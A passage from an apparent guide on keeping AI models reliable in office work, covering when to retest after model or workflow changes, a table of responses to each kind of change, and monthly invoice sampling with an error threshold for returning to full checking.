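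The strongest objection is that a model may be replaced before anyone finishes mapping where it is reliable. Providers release new models every few months, and no version is likely to last for the 50 months that the email test would take. Old results are still some evidence about a new version, but an update can make a model worse at a particular task, as when GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than its predecessor. For ordinary stakes, an office can retest each version, because 300 instances take only days to run. For very high stakes, it can't collect enough evidence about one version while that version is still in use, so it has to rely on protections that still work after an update, such as spending limits, backups, restricted permissions and a person who checks.

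### When to test again

Zhao notes that a change in the software, its configuration or its environment can invalidate a reliability claim. The team can decide in advance how to respond to each kind of change.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the saved instances on both versions and grade those with different answers |
| New prompt, tool or document format | Repeat the test for every type of task it affects |
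| Different mix of work | Recalculate the overall error rate, and test any new type |
| New checker, or a much heavier workload for the old one | Plant known errors and measure the detection rate again |
| More errors than expected in the monthly sample | Check everything until a new test is complete |
| One serious error | Suspend the model's permission for that task and find the cause |
| Larger loss per error | Choose the mode of use again with the existing error rates |

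Retesting takes little work where the right answers don't change. The team already knows the correct code for its 400 saved invoices, so a program can grade a new model on them within minutes, but emails still need human graders. The team should replace some of the saved instances each time, because a prompt that staff have adjusted to suit the old ones will score too well on them.

Providers can also change a model without announcing it, so the team needs to keep checking its monthly sample of 50 domestic invoices. At the error rate in the test, a sample would contain three or more errors less than 1% of the time, so three is a reasonable threshold for returning to full checking. The sample would reach that threshold in about nine months out of ten if the error rate rose to 10%, but in only about one month in five if it rose to 3%, and the team would probably need several months to notice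 the smaller rise.
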